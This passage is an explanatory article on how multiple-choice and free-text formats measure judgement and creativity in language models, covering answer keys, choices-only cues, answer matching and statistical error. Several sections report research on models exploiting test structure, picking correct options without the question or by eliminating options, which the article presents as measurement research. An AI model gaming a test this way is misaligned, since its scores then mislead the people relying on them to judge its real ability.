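# Multiple-Choice and Free-Text Formats for Testing Judgement and Creativity in Language Models

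## Picking an answer and writing one: the terms and the basic trade-off

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The questions come in two main formats. A choice item asks the model to pick from a fixed list of answers, one or more of which count as correct. In a free-text task, the model writes its own answer.

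Choice items came to AI research from human testing. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs*, trace them to an American reading test of 1914. By their count, such items made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, but only about 7% of requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something. Nearly all the rest asked for text. This mismatch matters most where no fact determines which answer is best, as in advice, taste or creative work.

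Suppose a model has to write a slogan for an umbrella shop. It might answer "Let it pour", "Dry since 1962", or something nobody has thought of, and someone then has to judge how good the answer is. A multiple-choice item removes the need for that judgement, but the test author has to build the item first.

The test's author first chooses a key, the option that counts as correct, such as "Let it pour". "Dry since 1962" then gets no credit, though the shop's owner might well prefer it, and neither does any other good slogan that is not on the list. This is the largest loss in the conversion. A model can't show that it would have written a better slogan than the key, and it can pick the key even if it could never have written it.

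The author must also write distractors, the options that the test counts as wrong. Suppose these are "We sell umbrellas", "Sunshine in every bottle" and "Umbrellas for buyers of umbrellas". The item then tests something much narrower than the original task, namely whether the model prefers a short joke to a flat statement, a slogan for some other product and a clumsy repetition. Distractors this weak make the item easy. Swapping in "Dry since 1962" makes it hard, but for a bad reason, since many people would say that the key is wrong. Distractors should be plausible but incorrect, and a slogan plausible enough to tempt anyone is often good enough to be right. A model can also sometimes identify the key from the wording of the options without seeing the question, which is what choices-only accuracy measures.

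Last, the author fixes the scoring rule, which gives one point for the key and nothing for anything else. Random picking then earns 25% on average, the chance level of a four-option item. The rule gives the second-best slogan the same score as the worst, and a lucky guess the same score as a considered choice. Balepur and colleagues recommend some remedies from education, such as subtracting points for wrong answers or asking for a degree of confidence in each option. These recover some of the lost detail, but not the missing slogans.

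A computer can mark a multiple-choice test in a moment and produce the same total every time. Free text lacks these advantages. Cook and Clauser (2015) observe in *The generated response option item* that written answers in professional examinations often have many correct variants, and that both human markers and scoring software add cost and error. They propose a halfway format in which the candidate types a few letters and the computer lists the stored answers that match, so that "guinea" brings up four countries. This works well for geography, where the list of countries is finite, but not for writing slogans, because nobody can store every possible slogan.

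### Judgement, production and creativity

Judgement here means the ability to tell better answers from worse ones, even when no fact settles which is better. Production is the ability to write a good answer without seeing one first. The slogan item tests judgement, and the original task tests production. A person can judge slogans well but write them badly, and Balepur and colleagues cite evidence that language models can also do one without reliably doing the other.

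According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), psychologists widely accept that a creative product is both new and valuable, where "valuable" often means fit for the task. By this definition, the umbrella slogan "Keeps you dry" isn't creative, because it suits the task but is already common. "Gravel thinks in Tuesdays" also fails, because it is new but would not sell umbrellas.

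Philosophers dispute parts of this definition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird argue that a creative thing need not be good in any way, and give the example of an ingenious torture device that fails at its purpose because it kills too fast. Maria Kronfeldner adds the condition that the maker must not have copied the thing. On her view, a slogan that a model repeats from its training text is not creative, even if it looks new to the reader, and a test that examines only the slogan cannot detect the copying.

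Kim and Runco point out in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that turning the definition into a number is harder still. In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) score creativity as novelty times quality, where novelty is how far an answer departs from what is usual. If both run from 0 to 1, a bizarre slogan with novelty 0.9 and quality 0.1 scores 0.09, while a moderately fresh, moderately good one with 0.5 on each scores 0.25. A plain average would give both slogans 0.5. Other researchers use different rules, and Wang and colleagues found in a review of 82 papers that the results can conflict. Studies that measure distance in meaning report strong creative performance by language models, while studies that use expert rubrics report substantial limitations, so a creativity score means little unless the reader knows how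 it was calculated.

The "fit" half of the definition is easier to check in some tasks than in others. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind* (2025) describes tests, in programming for instance, that first check whether an answer works and then assess creativity only among the answers that pass. No such check exists for a slogan. A choice item can at most test whether a model recognises a fresh slogan. It cannot measure the novelty of the model's own work, because somebody else wrote every option.

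### The set of acceptable answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, define the difference between the formats formally. Let *S* be the set of all texts a model could write, and let *A* be the subset of acceptable answers to a given question. In a free-text task, the model writes a response *R*, and the scorer decides whether *R* is in *A*. In a multiple-choice task, the item writer takes one member of *A* as the key and *n* texts from outside *A* as distractors, and the model has to tell the key from the distractors. A random guess is correct with probability 1/(*n* + 1).

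Separating the right option from the wrong ones is easier than judging whether any given text lies in *A*. A model that can judge every text can solve every choice item by checking the options one at a time. But a model can solve choice items without being able to judge every text, because each item guarantees that one option is right. It can arrive at "Let it pour" by rejecting the other three slogans, without any view on whether "Let it pour" is good.

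The size of *A* also affects how easy it is to produce a member. A program that drew texts at random from *S* until one landed in *A* would need |*S*|/|*A*| draws on average, so a larger *A* makes this easier. It doesn't necessarily make members easier to recognise. There are endlessly many odd numbers and good slogans, but a number's last digit shows whether it is odd, while there is no such simple test for a good slogan.

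Chandak and colleagues assume that someone can settle whether any given response is correct, so that *A* has a definite boundary. This assumption is reasonable for most exam questions. It also underlies answer matching, in which a model checks whether a free-text answer means the same as a reference answer. They warn that the method loses its guarantee when a question has several different correct answers, unless the reference list covers them. No list could cover every acceptable slogan, because copywriters can always write new ones. Matching the meaning of a reference slogan would not be enough either, since "Allow the rain to fall heavily" means much the same as "Let it pour" but fails as a slogan.

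People can also disagree about which answers belong in *A*. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* quotes the psychologist Morris Stein, who defined a creative work as a novel one "accepted as tenable or useful or satisfying by a group" at some point in time. On that definition, *A* for the umbrella shop depends on who judges the answers and when. The shop's owner would have one set, its customers another, and customers in 1962 might have had a third.

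Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that people often disagree about which of two answers to an open-ended request is better. They gathered about 26,000 such requests that users had made to GPT-4, including one for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. For each of 50 such prompts, they collected 25 human ratings of each of 15 answers and 25 human judgements of each of 10 pairs of answers. For some pairs, the judgements were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Any single answer key for those pairs would mark a large share of reasonable people wrong.

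### Where a key comes from

When no fact settles which answer is correct, test authors usually base the answer key on their own view, a panel of experts, a vote among many people, or a later outcome, and that choice determines what the score means.

If the author of the umbrella item marks their own favourite answer as correct, the score measures agreement with the author. It helps a little if a second person approves the key, as happened for each item in CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. An author can also derive the key from a theory, as in some tests of emotional skill in humans, and the score then measures agreement with the theory. *Measuring Teachers’ Social-Emotional Competence* defends this approach because it lets people see why an answer counts as effective. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) gives as its drawback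 that not everyone accepts any one theory and that psychological theories fit the evidence imperfectly.

An expert key measures agreement with a profession, so the test's author has to decide how to score answers when the profession is split. One solution is partial credit. In the original version of the emotional intelligence test that Mayer and colleagues revised, an option chosen by 81% of the experts earned 0.81 points. Some medical examinations give the most popular expert answer a full point and scale the others against it. In an example from *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, 17 of 20 experts choose one answer and three choose another, so a student earns 1 point for the majority answer and 3/17, or 0.18, for the minority one.

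For the revised test, Mayer and colleagues instead had eight psychologists consult manuals of published research, discuss their disagreements and drop items that had no clear answer. This gives a less ambiguous answer key, but it also removes the questions on which experts disagree. That may be acceptable for a test of emotional knowledge, but it might leave a test of slogans with only dull items.

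Many benchmarks set their answer key by vote. Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations, used the majority answer of five people. The score then measures agreement with common opinion, and Mayer and colleagues report an old objection to this: a general consensus may fail to identify people who are unusually good at the task. A model that judged slogans better than the public would lose a point whenever its better judgement led it to a different answer. An author who is unsure of the key can at least score the same answers with two keys, as *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality* does, using ratings from four experts for one and the proportions of respondents who chose each option for the other.

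Finally, the shop could hang each slogan in its window for a month and count the customers. With an answer key based on this outcome, the score measures prediction and doesn't depend directly on anyone's taste. But a wet month can make any slogan look good. An outcome key also takes time to collect and exists only for slogans that someone has used.

### Repeatable scores and disputed keys

Replicability is how closely the scores and the ranking of models match when the same team or another one repeats a test. Ambiguity is how much reasonable people can disagree about which answer is right or what score it deserves. The two are easy to confuse because free text often has low replicability and high ambiguity. But a multiple-choice item can be both highly replicable and highly ambiguous. Once the answer key is fixed, every team that marks the same picks gets the same total, even if the key is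 doubtful. Reasonable people may still disagree with the author's choice of key, but the results don't show that disagreement.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, looked for that disagreement. They asked people to rate the plausibility of each option in 250 items from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, from 1 to 5, without seeing the other options. In 22.4% of the items, the key was not the option with the highest average. In one item, Ash makes up for a failed test by retaking it, and the question is how Ash will feel. The key, "accomplished", had the lowest average at 3.6, compared with 4.2 for "relieved" and 4.8 for "proud".

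The 22.4% probably overstates the share of bad keys. Only five people rated each option, and when other people saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the key in over 87% of cases. Still, when Palta and colleagues read the doubtful items, they found ambiguity and ill-fitting options much more often than in a comparison group of items. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 agreed with the key on 53.8% of the doubtful Social IQa items and 89.9% of the others, while people agreed with it on 71.2% and 94.4%. Some of the model's "errors" on the doubtful items may have been reasonable answers, which every rerun of the test would again count as errors.

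Votes can also hide whether people like more than one option. If 100 people choose between "Let it pour" and "Dry since 1962" and split evenly, each person may love one and strongly dislike the other, or they may all like both and have ticked one box because the form allowed only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this format forced choice and compares it with one in which people mark every option they find reasonable. The paper studies model judges, which are language models that score or compare answers, normally without a reference answer. In one test, five commercial models judged the toxicity of texts. The usual check, agreement with a single human label per text, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings.

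### How far chance moves a score

Even with a perfect answer key, a score depends on which questions are in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

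If a model answers 50% of 100 items correctly, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, so the margin is about 10 percentage points. With 2,500 items, the standard error is √(0.25/2,500) = 0.01 and the margin is about 2 points, so 25 times as many items make the score five times as precise. By the same formula, a model that picks at random on 100 four-option items will usually score between about 17% and 33%, so a score of 31% is weak evidence that the model has any judgement.

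Comparing two models takes more care. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52, a gap that chance easily produces. Comparing the models question by question reduces this noise, because similar models tend to fail on the same questions. Ten items about the same umbrella shop give less information than ten items about ten shops, so related items make a score less precise. When Miller corrected for such grouping on a reading test, the standard error was about three times as large.

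Adding items to a test does not fix a doubtful answer key. If the keyed answer is questionable for one item in five, that share stays the same at 2,500 items, and the narrow margin of error makes the score look more trustworthy than it is.

Free text brings in two more sources of variation. One is the model itself, which may write a good slogan on one try and a poor one on the next. Its multiple-choice picks can vary too, but if it answers without reasoning in writing first, a researcher can remove that variation by using the probability it assigns to each option. This doesn't work for slogans, so the usual remedy is to collect several answers per task and average their scores. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%, two answers per task cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Collecting more answers can never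 cut it by more than two thirds, because the variation from the choice of tasks remains. Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness setting instead, since that changes the behaviour under test.

The other source is the scorer. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) cites an experiment with open-ended problems in which human evaluators often disagreed, largely because they had understood the questions to different degrees. Model judges also give inconsistent scores. When *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had the same judge rate the same answer ten times, at least one rating in five differed from that judge's most frequent score. Averaging reduces this random variation, but it doesn't remove a bias that the judge shows every time. It can also make results look more precise than they are. If a team collects five slogans for each of 100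 shops and has three people score each slogan, it has 1,500 scores but only 100 tasks, and a margin of error calculated from 1,500 would be far too narrow.

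## Exam questions with and without their options

Exam questions are useful for measuring how answer options affect a model's score. Most have an undisputed answer, so marking depends little on taste, and a researcher can give a model the same question with and without its options. A large gap between the two scores then suggests that the options caused the difference.

### Picking the key without the question

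A more drastic test removes the question and leaves only the options. In July 2025, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to pick the correct option this way. They trained it on one part of each benchmark and tested it on another. If the options contained no clues to the answer, it should have scored at the chance level.

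| Benchmark | Content | Chance level | Choices-only accuracy of trained Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, revised | common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | how a short description continues | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | a cleaned subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder MMLU with ten options | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% |
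| MMMU-Pro | questions about images | 10% | 51% |

On MMMU-Pro the model saw neither the question nor the image.

These figures measure how much the options reveal about the answer, but they don't show that ordinary models use that information. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can read the question may not need such cues. A stronger classifier might find cues that this one missed, so Chandak and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

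### Where the cues come from

In HellaSwag, the correct ending is a real continuation written by a person, and an early GPT model wrote the wrong endings. One item printed in *HellaSwag* (2019) describes a bearded man talking to a camera. In the correct ending, he holds up a razor and begins to shave. In one wrong ending he is eating on a ladder, and another ends with a man playing "another person's flute". Most readers could pick the correct ending without reading the description.

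In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's public test set. It found utterly implausible wording among the distractors of 85.1% of them, including a tip about car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". When the team deleted the descriptions from the items, a group of open models kept about 68% of their picks, including wrong ones. Llama 3.2 1B kept 69%, with 43% of all its picks right both times and 26% wrong both times.

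The same group tried to keep only HellaSwag's sound items in GoldenSwag. When shown only the answer options, untrained models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained Qwen3-4B scored higher. The cleaning evidently left cues that people hadn't noticed but a trained model could find.

TruthfulQA has a similar history. It began in 2021 as a free-text test, and many of its reference answers were deliberate paraphrases of one another, to help a scorer recognise different wordings. In the multiple-choice version, these paraphrases became clues to which options were wrong. One item asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and its options include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Since these mean the same thing and only one option can be correct, a test-taker can rule out both.

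Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, therefore introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question, as similar in form and length as possible. They doubted that models had used the old clues much, because nearly every model they tried, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored higher on the new version. That is weak evidence, since random guessing scores 50% on average with two options and at most 20% with the five or six in the old items.

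The new pairs also contain cues. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) reduced each answer to six numbers, such as its length in words and its count of negations. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that contains no facts about the world, used these numbers to distinguish true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. Most of this accuracy came from negation. According to the project's web page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of this may be unavoidable, because the true answer to a question about a myth is often "no".

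Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that most reinforced the pattern, refitting the formula after each removal. They put back any pairs that did no harm, which left 476 of the 790. The formula's accuracy fell to 52.2%, and 14 open models kept nearly the same ranking.

The trained Qwen3-4B's 83% may reflect knowledge as well as style. Many TruthfulQA options are full sentences that are true or false by themselves, such as "No, water cannot be turned into wine", so a model that knows the fact can pick the true one. Namjoo and colleagues suspect that this explains much of language models' accuracy on such pairs without the question.

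### Why more distractors can make things worse

To make guessing less effective, MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors, which took most items from four options to ten and cut the chance level from 25% to 10%. The trained Qwen3-4B nevertheless scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Its score as a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score was (0.39 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.19 on MMLU and (0.41 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.34 on MMLU-Pro.

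The likely reason is that a machine wrote the new distractors and people wrote the keys. A classifier that recognises the machine's style could discard all six added options, leaving the original four, and on four-option MMLU items it already scored 39%. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their numbers. If it is right, the extra options lower the chance level without making the key harder to identify.

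Other cues are cruder. In one MMLU-Pro item about the entropy of a gas, the correct answer is 0, the only one of the ten options without the unit J/K. In a biology item, the correct answer is by far the longest option.

Results are more mixed for models without special training. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, prompted 27 models with the options alone and measured the results on the same chance-corrected scale. Most of them gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, though two Mistral models gained more. Harder distractors therefore often help against these models, but they don't protect against a model that has learned what correct answers look like.

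### Answer matching, step by step

Chandak and colleagues propose to withhold the options and keep the rest of the item. Their method, answer matching, has four steps:

1. Give the model under test the question alone and let it write an answer.
2. Take the key from the original item as the reference answer.
3. Show a second model, the matcher, the question, the written answer and the reference, and ask whether the two answers mean the same in that context.
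4. Mark the written answer correct if the matcher says that they do.

Balepur and colleagues use the example question "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?", for which the reference answer is "energy". A matcher should accept "they are all kinds of energy" and reject "electricity", which requires very little knowledge of physics. A model judge without the reference has to know the answer itself, so its task is almost as hard as taking the exam.

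Chandak and colleagues tested the method on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The answers are numbers or formulas, so a rule-based program can check them reliably, and its verdicts served as the ground truth. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often each scoring method's verdict on an answer matched the program's.

Raw agreement can mislead here. If a model gets 70% of its answers right, a lazy scorer that marks everything correct agrees with the ground truth 70% of the time. Scott's pi corrects for this:

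π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If one scorer marks a share *p* of the answers correct, the other marks a share *q* correct, and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, then *P*ₑ = *m*² + (1 − *m*)². A pi of 1 means perfect agreement, and a pi of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

For the lazy scorer, *p* = 0.7, *q* = 1 and *m* = 0.85, so *P*ₑ = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745. Its pi is (0.70 − 0.745)/0.255, or about −0.18, which shows that it is useless. A careful scorer that marks 70% of answers correct and agrees with the ground truth on 90% of all answers has *P*ₑ = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 and a pi of 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76. Chandak and colleagues prefer Scott's pi to the better-known Cohen's kappa because, at a given level of agreement, kappa gives a higher score to a scorer whose overall pass rate is further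 from the true one.

| Scoring method on MATH (2025) | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Show the question alone, then take the option to which the model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Ask the model about each option separately, true or false | 0.43 |
| Model judge without a reference (DeepSeek v3, 671 billion parameters) | 0.72 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
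| Answer matching with DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |

The tiny Qwen3 model scored far more accurately with the reference than DeepSeek v3, a model about 400 times its size, did without it. DeepSeek v3 went from 0.72 to 0.98 when given the reference, so the missing reference explains nearly all of its earlier errors.

In 85% of multiple choice's errors, Qwen2.5-7B picked the right option for a problem that it couldn't solve without the options. The true-or-false method shows that a plausible average can hide grading errors. It put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to answer matching's 52%, but its pi of 0.43 shows that it often credited the wrong answers.

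### Human grading

Chandak and colleagues graded answers written in ordinary words by hand, because no program can reliably check them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B answered questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two of the researchers independently compared about 800 answers per benchmark with the reference answers, using web searches and calculators where needed. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. The comparison used the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that met both criteria.

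The larger recent matchers, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. Model judges without the reference agreed less with the human graders, and multiple choice agreed even less. More than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were answers they passed but the humans had failed.

This is good evidence that models can match answers to references. It is weaker evidence that the references are right, because the human graders relied on the same references and often lacked the expertise to question them. No one tried to fool the matchers either, for instance by having a model write a vague answer or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only when a matcher grades it.

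### Changed rankings and costs

Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models from 2024 and 2025 by both their multiple-choice and written answers, to check whether a flawed test could still put models in the right order. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the ranking when they had to write their answers. On GPQA-Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku climbed, perhaps because their makers had tuned them for conversation. Changing the matcher did not significantly change the order. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points when models had to write their answers, and the best model reached about 60%, so a benchmark that looked nearly solved as multiple choice still had room to distinguish between models.

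Answer matching uses a second model, but it cost no more than multiple choice when that model was DeepSeek v3, and it could cost less with Llama 4 Scout. Most of the expense comes from the text that the tested models write, and they wrote more when they had options. Typically a model solved the problem first, found that its answer wasn't among the options, and then tried again or worked through the options one by one.

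### Options before or after the reasoning

Raman and colleagues set out to measure that second attempt. They tested 27 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks. Some were reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The researchers varied when a model saw the options. In one condition, it saw them with the question and could reason about both. In another, it never saw them and wrote its own answer. In a third, it reasoned about the question alone, then saw the options and had to name a letter at once.

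Raman and colleagues report that models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could reason over the options than when they wrote their own answers. The gap must have been smaller for o3, which scored 77% without options and so could gain at most 23 points. Multiple choice remained a good guide to a model's free-text ability when the model did all its reasoning before the options appeared.

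Some of the gap is plain luck, since a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess. To remove the luck, Raman and colleagues define exploitation as

*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT(*k* − 1)/*k*

where *A*_MC is the accuracy with options, *A*_FT is the accuracy in free text and *k* is the number of options. Suppose that a model scores 80% with four options and 60% without. Then *E* = (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

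The same result comes from considering a model that solves 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. It would get a quarter of the remaining 40% right, for a total score of 70%. The actual model scored 80%, so on 10 questions in every 100 the options helped it by more than allowing a lucky guess.

*E* doesn't show how the options helped. Working out a number and picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. In other cases, the model might have eliminated options or tested each one in an equation. Options also give harmless help, such as showing the expected unit or level of detail. A strict program marked the free-text answers, so it may have rejected some right answers in an unexpected form, which would make *E* too large.

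Reasoning models generally had higher *E* than other models. Among them, smaller models mostly had the highest values. This is partly because nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so those that also did well without options had little to gain from them.

Teachers often write a distractor to catch a particular misunderstanding, so a student who picks it reveals that misunderstanding. But the lay summary of the 2026 conference version, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, warns that a model's wrong pick is often misleading about the mistake it made.

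### "None of the above"

To make elimination harder, Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". In one question out of *k*, it replaced the correct answer and so became the right choice. In the others, it replaced a random wrong option. Always choosing it therefore scores 1/*k*, the same as chance.

When the question was hidden, this change cut reasoning models' advantage over other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. The reasoning models also picked the new option 56% of the time, although it was right in only 25% of items. Their written reasoning suggests that they often treated the task as a trick question.

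When reasoning models worked on the question first and then saw options that included "none of the above", they scored 2 to 15 points lower than on ordinary items. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose "none of the above" in only 58% of the items where it was correct, and chose a wrong option in the rest.

The option "no other option is correct" suits questions with a definite answer. It would be of little use for slogans, where it could mean that no other slogan is good enough, and people disagree about what is good enough.

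### Option order and reading the answer

Multiple-choice scores are also less repeatable than they look. In their review of the format, Balepur and colleagues cite studies in which models changed their answers when researchers reordered the options, replaced the letters A to C with other symbols or rephrased the prompt. Some models favour certain positions in the list, and reordering the options can change which model ranks first. Shuffling the options for every question spreads out this position bias, and free text avoids it.

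Even finding out which option a model picked can be difficult. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested eight small models, with one to eight billion parameters, on a corrected version of MMLU. When the models reasoned freely, a common method that searches for phrases such as "The answer is" found no answer in 8.2% of responses. The models' average accuracy was 57.6% by that method and 60.3% when a language model read the same responses.

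Scoring multiple choice is trivial only when the tested model writes nothing but a letter. The language models that read longer responses also missed contradictions. Molfese and colleagues gave them 1,000 responses whose reasoning supported one option but whose last line named another. Human readers would call such responses invalid, but the better reader model caught only 1.9% of them. Forcing the tested models to reply in a fixed format made the reading more reliable but somewhat lowered their accuracy on scientific and mathematical questions.

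### The case for repairing multiple choice

Balepur and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still want to keep multiple choice for testing comprehension and checking facts. They argue that free-form evaluation is hard to extend to every subject, that its subjective scores are hard to reproduce, and that models can game it. They would rather fix multiple-choice tests with methods from educational testing, where people have worked on the same problems for decades.

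One fix is to write the correct answer and the distractors in the same style, from the same source, so that style doesn't reveal the answer. Another is the contrast set, a pair of items with the same options but different correct answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain". The first question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the second asks what increases moisture. A model that ignores the question can get both right only if it answers inconsistently when given the same options.

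Item response theory, a statistical method from exam boards, can help find bad items. It jointly estimates each test-taker's skill, each item's difficulty, and how well each item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Suppose only one model out of twenty solves an item. The success rate is 5% whichever model it is, but the item is probably hard if it is the best model, and the answer key is probably wrong if it is the worst.

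*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 benchmarks against a 19-rule rubric for exam writers. Every HellaSwag item broke at least two rules. Removing faulty items changed the ranking of models more than removing random items did. Repairing a benchmark can also introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro's machine-written distractors lowered scores as intended, but they left some items with implausible options or more than one correct answer. The fault counts are estimates, because the automatic checker agreed only moderately with human reviewers on writing errors.

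A separate defence is that answering correctly without seeing the question may not always be a fault. If the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and pick the can for that reason. The second route takes knowledge and some ingenuity.

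In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models from 2024 and 2025 the answer options without the question. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 samples of written reasoning from three of the models. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the hidden question. On ARC, when a model guessed a question and chose the correct answer, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer.

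Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the researchers call it soft evidence. It is still enough to show that choices-only accuracy isn't a simple count of broken items. They fix broken items by making the options more alike. One item asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the correct answer without seeing the question because the engine was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When a gas stove replaced the engine, the model no longer found the correct answer.

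Inferring a hidden question from four options is a real skill, but users seldom supply four options. If a test is meant to measure whether a model can answer a question unaided, an ingenious use of the options inflates the score just as a simple trick does.

### Questions with one answer

Answer matching avoids that problem but works for fewer questions. Many exam items make no sense without their options, such as those that begin "Which of the following". Others could have several good answers, and only the options show which one the author intended. Chandak and colleagues first screened MMLU-Pro automatically, keeping about 5,500 of 12,000 questions. They then drew 800 of these for human grading, and 493 met the graders' standards. Questions with numerical answers tended to remain, while the number of law, psychology and history questions fell sharply, so the method works least often in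 the subjects that leave most room for judgement.

A test author can fix some questions by making them more specific or by listing several reference answers. Neither works for the umbrella slogan, because no list could include every acceptable slogan, and a question specific enough to have one answer would have to reveal it.

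## Tests that make one model both produce and pick

Using a multiple-choice test to measure slogan writing assumes that a model that picks good slogans also writes good ones. Researchers can check this assumption by having one model do both tasks on the same material. Several teams have done so since 2022, though mostly with summaries, facts and exam questions. They disagree about whether models are better at producing or picking, and much of the disagreement comes from how they scored the two tasks.

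### The generator-discriminator gap

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) compared how well models perform as generators, which write answers, and as discriminators, which judge whether an answer has flaws. They call the difference in performance the generator-discriminator gap, a name they credit to Alex Gray. They trained each model on both tasks together so that it could use whatever it had learned in both.

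Saunders and colleagues measured how much a model's judgement improves its writing. The generator's score is the average quality of a single answer. The discriminator's score is the average quality of the answers the model keeps when it writes two answers to the same question and picks the one it rates higher. Both scores measure answer quality because subtracting the accuracy of right-or-wrong verdicts from the quality of written texts would mean little.

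Suppose a model writes two slogans and keeps the one it thinks is better, and 60% of the slogans it writes are good. If its judgement is no better than chance, 60% of the slogans it keeps will also be good, so the gap between the two rates is zero. With perfect judgement, it fails only when both slogans are bad, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so 84% of the kept slogans are good. A result of 72% would mean that the model gets half of the possible gain from its judgement.

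The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and people rated the summaries. A program could mark the other four tasks, which included adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order. The gap was positive except where a model couldn't do the task at all, so the models had some judgement that their first attempts didn't use. A positive gap doesn't show whether a better judge is a better writer, because it only requires a model to choose between two of its own answers better than chance.

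The human ratings were also less reliable than they seem. In a related experiment, people found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries when they worked alone and in 78% when they saw criticisms written by a model. Some of the extra flaws were trivial, but others were serious.

### The Generative AI Paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2023) hypothesized in *The Generative AI Paradox* that if a person and a model produce equally good work on some task, the person will understand that kind of work considerably better. Because this compares models with people, it can be true even if a model's picking score is higher than its writing score, so it doesn't contradict the OpenAI result.

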